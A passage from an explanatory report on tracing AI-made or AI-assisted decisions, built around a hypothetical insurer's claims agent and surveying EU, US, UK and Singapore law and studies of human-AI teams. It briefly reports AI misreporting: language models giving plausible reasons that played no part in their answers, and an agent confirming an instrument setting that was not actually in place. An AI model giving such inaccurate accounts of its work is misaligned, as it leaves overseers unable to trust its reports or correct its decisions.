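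The delay also has a lasting effect, because under Article 111 a high-risk system on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the date can go on selling identical ones. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting the logging rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those meant for private companies have no such deadline.

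How long an AI agent stays exempt depends on what counts as a significant design change. If replacing the underlying language model counts, many agents would soon lose the exemption, because providers keep retiring old models. If it doesn't, an agent could change a great deal and remain exempt. The rule also gives providers a reason to avoid improvements that would bring an old system under the Act.

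Some delay was reasonable, because providers can't get an independent assessment from bodies that no government has yet appointed. Delaying every duty by 16 months while exempting older private systems indefinitely is harder to defend.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, covers the kitchen floor claim whether or not the agent is high-risk. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

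The refusal almost certainly qualifies, since nobody at the insurer read the claim and the customer did not receive a payment she believes her policy guarantees. The insurer would probably argue that automation was necessary for the contract, but that would be difficult to show because handlers used to do the same work. Even if the argument succeeded, the customer could insist that a person reconsider the claim.

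A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each decision, or by buying a score from someone else and treating it as advice. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving the second approach on 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

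The court disagreed, for three reasons. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling the applicant. And the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost every case, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

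The court also worried that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

Suppose the insurer relied on a score in the same way. A damage-assessment company rates each claim for the likelihood of a slow leak, and a handler refuses 98 of every 100 claims that score above 80. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score could well be the real decision, even though a handler signs the refusal letter. The court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and handlers might agree with the scores this often because the scores are accurate. Planting some claims with deliberately wrong scores would show whether handlers were just following them. The ruling doesn't settle how the insurer and the assessor would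 share their duties, which would depend partly on whether the assessor was acting only on the insurer's instructions.

In C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the court considered how much a company must explain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

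That suggestion is much like a counterfactual explanation, such as the one involving the note about damp. Copying the agent's statement about staining into a letter would be riskier, because the explanation has to describe what the company actually did with the customer's data.

The court also limited companies' ability to withhold an explanation to protect trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

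The AI Act amendment of July 2026 left these rights in place. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a separate bill that would reword Article 22 to make it easier for companies to argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract. If legislators accept that wording, the insurer could defend the refusal more easily, but the customer could still ask for a person to review it.

### What insurance supervisors expect

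In August 2025, the EU's insurance supervisor published an opinion on AI (EIOPA, 2025) that fits the claims agent better than the AI Act does. It covers record-keeping, fairness, explainability and human oversight. According to *Integrating AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, the opinion applies existing insurance law to AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk and adds no new requirements.

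According to GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector*, EIOPA expects insurers to document the whole process, from collecting data and choosing an algorithm to the rationale for decisions. The insurer's log lacked that rationale. EIOPA also wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk, so an insurer would have some discretion over how much to record about a €4,200 claim. A supervisor could still reasonably ask why the insurer keeps so little evidence when its agent refuses claims without human review.

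### The United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since long before language models existed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered, and "You did not meet our internal standards" isn't enough. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender can't excuse a vague answer by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. Lenders must keep the application and related records for 25 months in most consumer cases.

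Under this duty, a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse credit unless the lender can identify the main reasons for the model's refusals. Language models make compliance harder because they can produce a specific, plausible reason that played no part in their answer.

Banks also follow supervisory guidance on models. The main document used to be SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued in 2011. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff test them, and document each one well enough for an outsider to understand how it works. In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank can still apply the same practices to an AI loan agent, but the guidance no longer clearly calls for them.

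California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. They have to notify people before using it, explain its logic on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The final rules don't list insurance among the covered decisions.

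The California rules are unusually precise about human involvement. The person reviewing an output must know how to interpret it, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who confirmed a recommendation without opening the file would not meet these requirements, and the business would have to treat the decision as automated.

Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions in 2024, then postponed it and replaced it before it took effect. The new version, due to start on 1 January 2027, drops the general duty to guard against discrimination. It mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain bad outcomes and offer human review. Illinois's SB 315 is aimed at the developers of the most advanced models, so it wouldn't help someone challenge a refused claim.

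In most states, a policyholder with a ruined floor would rely on older insurance law. State rules on unfair claims practices commonly require an insurer to explain promptly and accurately why it refused a claim, whether a person or software made the decision.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and data before launch, naming the people responsible for it, requiring human approval at significant points, and monitoring it afterwards. An insurer that followed this advice would probably have had a person approve the refusal before the letter was sent. But the framework is voluntary, so a customer couldn't use it to force the insurer to reopen a claim.

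The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally lets companies make significant decisions without human involvement unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. Companies must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a routine signature shouldn't be enough to avoid these safeguards. A British insurer could automate the refusal more freely than an EU insurer, but would still need a working appeals process.

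### How long to keep the records

| Duty | Who bears it | Retention period | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a high-risk system that can log events (AI Act, Article 12) | Provider | None set in this article | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider | None set | Same dates |
| Keep automatic logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | At least six months, or as financial services law requires | Same dates |
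| Keep technical documentation (Article 18) | Provider | Ten years | Same dates |
| Tell people about a high-risk system's role in decisions (Article 26) | Deployer | None set | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain a decision based on a high-risk system (Article 86) | Deployer | None set | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |
| Offer human review and explain automated decisions (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | Company that controls the data | No longer than necessary | May 2018 |
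| Give reasons for refusing credit (US, Regulation B) | Lender | 25 months in most consumer cases | Already applies |
| Notify people, explain the logic and offer an opt-out (California) | Business using the technology | 24 months for records of people's requests | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |

Only the GDPR row applies to the claims agent, and it sets no fixed number of months, so the insurer has to choose a retention period and be able to justify it. Keeping every photograph for ten years would be hard to defend. The insurer could reasonably keep the full decision record until the time for complaints and lawsuits has passed, then delete the photographs and keep only what its supervisor requires.

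## Are decisions easier to trace when AI assists people instead of replacing them?

A person who makes a decision is easier to hold to account than an AI agent, but her decision can be harder to reconstruct. Suppose the insurer had kept its claims handlers and given them an AI tool that summarises each file. On 10 February a handler opens the kitchen floor claim and reads:

"The claim is for €4,200. The customer reports a burst pipe. Staining in photographs 2 and 4 suggests a leak of several weeks. An earlier note on file records damp (2023)."

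She looks at photograph 2, agrees, and signs the refusal letter. The summary left out that the old note was about the bathroom and that the weather report showed a hard frost. She could have found both facts by opening the documents, but she had only five minutes.

At that pace the insurer needs about 21 full-time handlers for its 2,000 daily claims, and each decides about 95.

| | Automated | Augmented |
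|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse to send the letter | Nobody, because nobody reads it first | The handler |
| Who answers for it | The head of claims | The handler for her judgement, and the head of claims for the tool, the rules and the workload |
| What the software logs by default | Most of the agent's actions, and the letter | The summary, the outcome, the time and the handler's name |
| What is lost | Knowledge from outside the file, and the chance that someone objects | What the handler read, what she first thought, and why she decided as she did |
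| How far an error spreads | To every similar claim | From a handler, to some of her 95 claims a day; from the summary tool, to all 21 handlers |
| What an audit can test | The whole decision, by rerunning it with one input changed | The summary, by rerunning it; the handler only by questioning her or testing her on other claims |

### What the handler adds

Unlike an agent, the handler can explain the refusal, answer questions about it and face consequences, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. She also has the authority to pay the claim without asking anyone.

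She may know things that aren't in the file. If three customers from the same street have reported burst pipes that morning, she may suspect frost, whereas each summary covers only one claim. She can ring the customer and ask which room the old note was about. If the target of reducing payouts by 8 per cent leads to letters she doesn't want to sign, she can tell her team leader. The officers whom Robodebt bypassed could have done the same.

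This matters most in difficult cases. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) quotes Peter McCrory, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that its Claude models tend to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human direction more valuable there. He said this in January, and the models have improved since, so what counts as difficult has probably changed.

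### What her signature leaves out

The handler chose "gradual damage" from a list and typed nothing else. If the customer complains a month later, the handler will have decided about 2,000 other claims since and may not remember this one.

Even someone who remembers making a decision may explain it wrongly. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. People can sincerely give a plausible reason that had little to do with their choice, much as a language model can.

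An auditor can restore an agent to its earlier state and run the claim again, but cannot do this with the handler, who now knows that the customer is disputing the refusal. The auditor could instead give handlers a set of old claims, half of them with a sentence about earlier damp in the summary and half without. This test would need about 900 claims in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 15 to 20 per cent. Handlers would take 150 hours to process all 1,800 claims at five minutes each, while an agent could do it in 12 hours of computer time.

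The AI may also have shaped the decision without recommending anything. An article in TechTarget, a trade publication, describes this problem in hiring, where software can interview candidates, summarise their answers and score them before a recruiter sees anything. The recruiter still makes the decision, but may never learn what the summaries left out.

An omission is harder to challenge than a bad recommendation. If the tool had written "refuse this claim", the handler could have disagreed. But its summary didn't mention frost, and she didn't know anything was missing. All 21 handlers use the same tool, so they can all make the same mistake while appearing to have judged independently.

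### Recording the AI's influence

To trace an augmented decision, the insurer needs to know what the handler saw, what she thought before the AI could influence her, and what she changed and why. Its ordinary log contains none of this. If the software had shown her the claim form and photographs before the summary, the decision record could have included all three.

| Extra entry | For the kitchen floor claim |
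|---|---|
| What she saw | The exact text of the summary and the tool's version; photographs 2 and 4 opened, old note and weather report not opened |
| First judgement | "Pay", 10:02, before the summary appeared |
| Change | From "pay" to "refuse", 10:05 |
| Her reason | "Earlier damp on file" |

An auditor could see from this that the summary probably changed her mind and that she never opened the note it relied on. The customer could reply that the damp was in another room.

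A reviewer who reads the original documents and records her judgement before seeing the AI's summary avoids anchoring, but this takes longer. The insurer might therefore do it for a random one in 50 claims, or 40 a day, which would give it 1,000 reviewed claims in 25 working days.

Suppose the handlers' first judgement differed from the AI's in 100 of those, and that an experienced colleague later worked out who was right.

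| | AI was right | Handler's first judgement was right |
|---|---|---|
| Handler switched to the AI's answer | 50 | 20 |
| Handler kept her own answer | 6 | 24 |

Alone, the handlers would have got 44 of these claims right and the AI 56. Together they got 74 right, because the handlers often knew when to defer to the AI. The table also shows that the AI's advice led them to abandon 20 correct decisions. The insurer couldn't have found either figure from the final decisions alone.

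This test requires the tool to produce its own answer, even if handlers normally see only a summary. The 20 harmful switches would be the most useful cases to read, because the handlers' reasons might show that most of these switches involved the same omission.

### X-ray experiments with a full transcript

Scientists at several American laboratories kept everything a person and a group of AI agents wrote to each other. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions at a synchrotron, a machine that produces very intense X-rays. One scientist directed the agents over more than 50 active hours. A lead agent turned the scientist's instructions into tasks, and other agents ran the instrument, analysed the measurements, chose where to measure next and visualised the results.

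Afterwards, the researchers used an AI system to identify each idea, decision, finding and correction in the transcripts and link them, so that a reader could trace a decision back to whoever proposed it and forward to the code that implemented it. At least two of three AI checkers had to accept each link.

The scientist wrote less than 1 per cent of the text, measured in word fragments, and proposed about a fifth of the ideas, but made 31 to 38 per cent of the decisions. When someone other than the proposer decided on an idea, that person was the scientist a little over half the time.

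In turn, between 52 and 62 per cent of the scientist's own decisions used an idea or evidence from an agent. These decisions would probably appear in an ordinary laboratory notebook as the scientist's alone.

In one case, the scientist wanted the instrument to move in steps as small as 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements still fell on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, and another agent found and fixed the fault in the program. The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. Between 59 and 68 per cent of corrections involved more than one participant.

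The reconstruction is more reliable for totals than for single decisions. A human annotator who checked a sample confirmed between 62 and 86 per cent of the chains, depending on the type and the experiment, and two OpenAI models confirmed between 79 and 94 per cent. When Luthra and colleagues counted only chains that both models confirmed, the share of all decisions that drew on another participant fell only slightly, from 42–52 per cent to 37–46 per cent. But an auditor investigating one refused claim can't rely on a chain that has perhaps a one in four chance of being wrong. The insurer should record the links, with identifiers, when the decision is made rather than have an AI infer them later.

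All three sessions took place at one instrument with one scientist, who worked by typing. A claims handler who looks at a photograph and clicks "refuse" leaves no such conversation to analyse. The study also didn't compare the team with a fully automated system.

An autonomous experiment of this kind typically needs three human experts, for measurement, analysis and optimisation. Here one scientist worked with agents, which complicates the idea that AI was only assisting. The transcript is a far better record than three colleagues would have written, but there were two fewer people who might have objected.

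### When an algorithm makes discrimination easier to find

Suppose handlers refuse 18 per cent of claims from a poorer district and 10 per cent elsewhere. Each handler may honestly deny treating the district differently. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that this makes discrimination by people hard to prove, and that a decision process that includes an algorithm can be easier to examine.

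They treat the problem as one of attribution, meaning that an investigator has to find out where a disparity comes from. With a predictive model, there are a few definite places to look, because people had to choose what the model predicts, which information it may use and which past cases it learns from. An investigator can change one choice, train the model again and measure the disparity again. For the insurer's 8-point gap, the results might look like this:

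1. The original model learned to predict which claims handlers had refused in the past. Trained instead to predict which leaks a surveyor had found to be gradual, it gives a gap of 5 points.
2. The training cases included few burst pipes from the poorer district. With more of them, the gap falls to 3 points.
3. The last 3 points remain whatever the investigator changes. The district may have older plumbing and more slow leaks, or the surveyors may be biased too.

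Copying the handlers' past decisions accounted for much of the gap, which the investigator would not have established through interviews. The order of the changes can affect how much of the gap each one seems to explain, so the investigator should try more than one order.

Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that algorithms are objective. They call the people who build them the "Achilles' heel" because the results are very sensitive to the choices those people make. Their argument holds only if the company keeps the training data and a record of those choices, and an investigator can access both and run the model. The model must also have made the decision, or the auditor must at least be able to separate its output from what people did with it.

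The claims agent meets few of these conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about models that a company trains to predict one outcome. The insurer's agent uses another company's language model, which the insurer can't retrain and whose training data it has never seen. The insurer could still change the postcode in old claims to see whether it affects refusals, but this wouldn't show which choice in the model's training caused the effect.

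When AI assists the handlers, the auditor has to examine the summaries and the handlers' decisions separately. If the summaries from the poorer district mention old damp notes more often, the gap in refusals may start with the summaries. If the summaries are alike and the refusals still differ, the handlers are the more likely source.

### The case for leaving people out

Law professor Orly Lobel argues against assuming that human involvement improves a decision. In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), she writes that lawmakers compare AI with an ideal when they should compare it with the people who make the decisions now, who can be biased, tired and inconsistent. She proposes pairing a right to a human decision with a right to an automated one where that would be better.

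The argument for letting an AI agent decide alone is persuasive when someone can measure whether the agent or a person decides better. If the agent pays valid small claims within a minute, while human handlers take nine days and wrongly refuse some of them, requiring a handler would harm customers. The argument is much less persuasive when nobody agrees on the right answer, or when the company that measured the agent's accuracy also saves money by using it.

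Lobel's argument also assumes that adding a person to a good system can make it worse. The main evidence for that is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's survey of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, but about 0.64 better than people alone. An insurer can therefore expect its claims handlers to do better with an AI tool, but adding handlers to an accurate AI may make the results worse.

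In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55 per cent right, the AI got 73 per cent, and the two together got 69 per cent. In another, people identifying birds in photographs got 81 per cent right, the AI got 73 per cent, and the two together got 90 per cent. People seem to have been better at judging when to trust the AI in a task they were good at themselves.

These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most didn't involve large language models, but two later results fit the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the doctors, perhaps because they didn't know when to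 defer to it.

The other result comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. An AI system sorted the mammograms by risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. The trial compared AI-assisted doctors with unassisted ones, so it doesn't show how the AI would have done alone. But it suggests that deciding in advance which cases need more human attention can work better than giving a person every case along with the AI's opinion.

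None of these studies measured traceability, but they matter here because some companies keep a person in the process for accountability. If that person lowers accuracy and leaves no record of their reasons, customers get little benefit from the human involvement they pay for.

### How assistance turns into automation

A company can move from augmentation to automation without anyone approving the change. In January the insurer's handlers open the photographs before 90 per cent of refusals. They rarely disagree with the summary, so the claims manager raises the daily target from 95 claims to 160, which leaves three minutes for each. In June the software starts filling in the refusal letter. By December the target is 240 claims, the handlers open the photographs before 10 per cent of refusals, and nine people do the work of 21. According to the manual, a handler still decides every claim,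 but under European rules the decisions may by now count as solely automated.

Managers have an incentive to automate approvals because it could increase output. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. One of them tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards to comply. The article doesn't cover what happened to the quality of the reviews.

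The volume of work can have the same effect without any pressure from managers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Someone who monitors agents through a dashboard still oversees the work but no longer makes each decision.

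A description of who decides what in a company could be out of date within six months. Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. "Leading" means doing a task from start to finish under supervision. The figures are Anthropic's own, and few other companies are likely to have changed as fast.

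Changing the software people use may be enough to change how much they delegate to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 compares people who write blog posts with Claude in a chat or office tool with people who do it in Claude Code, a tool built for longer independent work. The median chat had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session had a single instruction from the person. People still delegated more in Claude Code when both groups used the same kind of model. Different people may prefer different tools, and some may have edited the post carefully afterwards. Still, an insurer that moved its claims handlers to a new tool could change who makes the decisions without realising it.

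People don't always delegate more as they gain experience. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely to hand over a task in one instruction and more likely to work on it with Claude. Their conversations were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjusting for task, model and country. However, Claude judged whether the conversations succeeded, and the data exclude people who had stopped using it. These users could also mostly choose how to work, unlike a claims handler who has to meet a target of 240 claims.

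The insurer can detect the drift with the measures it would use for reviewers, but it should set a threshold for what counts as automation before anyone has an interest in lowering it. The timing matters more than the exact figure, which might be that handlers open the photographs before at least 60 per cent of refusals each month. If they fall short in any month, the head of claims would have to lower the target or apply the stricter tests and sampling meant for an automated system.

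### How much AI use is automated?

Anthropic's Economic Index has the most detailed regular figures on whether AI assists people or replaces them. The figures cover the use of Anthropic's own product, Claude, which also classifies the conversations by answering questions about anonymised transcripts. Outsiders can't check these labels against the original conversations, and Axios points out that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary.

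The Index sorts conversations into five types:

| Type | What the user does | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task and takes the result | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Gives Claude a task, then sends it back for changes | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |
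| Learning | Asks Claude to explain something | Augmentation |

The January 2026 edition classified 52 per cent of November 2025 conversations on Claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude, as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation. Augmentation rose to 53 per cent in February 2026, according to PPC Land. The latest edition, from June, doesn't give an overall split.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software use it differently. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of their uses as automation. The share fell sharply in the data for February 2026, but probably not because people were doing more of the work themselves. Claude Code made up a growing part of that traffic. It splits one long job into many small requests, and the Index labels each one separately. PPC Land attributes the fall to this kind of classification change. Measured automation may therefore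 have fallen while Claude was doing more on its own.

The Index also uses "automation" and "augmentation" differently than an auditor would. It counts a conversation as automation if a handler types "summarise this claim", reads the result and decides the claim herself. It counts a conversation as augmentation if a manager spends an hour working out refusal rules with Claude, even if software then applies them to 2,000 claims a day without a handler. The Index measures how people work with Claude during a conversation and can't show who makes the decision afterwards. Its figures are therefore useful for following habits over time, but not for estimating how many decisions a person still controls.

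### Which tasks suit each approach

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives an economic reason for keeping people in some decisions. A company gains little from a manager's discretion when it can calculate the best choice in advance, but a lot when something unexpected can happen, such as a cheap supplier turning out to sell poor materials. Most tasks have both predictable and unpredictable parts, and whether to keep a person involved also depends on traceability.

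| Feature of the task | Favours automation | Favours augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| What settles the question | Facts already in the file | Judgement, or facts that someone has to go and find |
| Whether anyone can check the answer | Soon, and with little dispute | Late, or only if the person affected complains |
| What a mistake does | Little harm, which the company can undo | Serious harm before anyone can undo it |
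| How stable the cases are | New cases look like old ones | New kinds of case keep appearing |
| Who does better alone | The AI, on tests by someone independent | People, or each catches errors that the other misses |
| Time available | Too little for a person to read the documents | Enough to read them before seeing the AI's view |

The features can support different choices for the same claim, so it helps to divide the work. The insurer could let the agent pay straightforward claims, since a wrong payment costs the insurer money but doesn't leave a customer without a floor. It could check random samples to see whether the agent was paying too many. A handler would decide the 300 or so claims a day that the agent would have refused. She would look at the original documents and record her judgement before reading the agent's reasons.

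At ten minutes each, those 300 claims would take 50 hours a day, or the work of about seven people on seven-hour days. The insurer would still save most of the cost of 21 handlers, and a person would have read the file before each refusal. If the insurer left this work to only two people, they could not read every file in that much detail and would in effect be signing decisions the AI had made.
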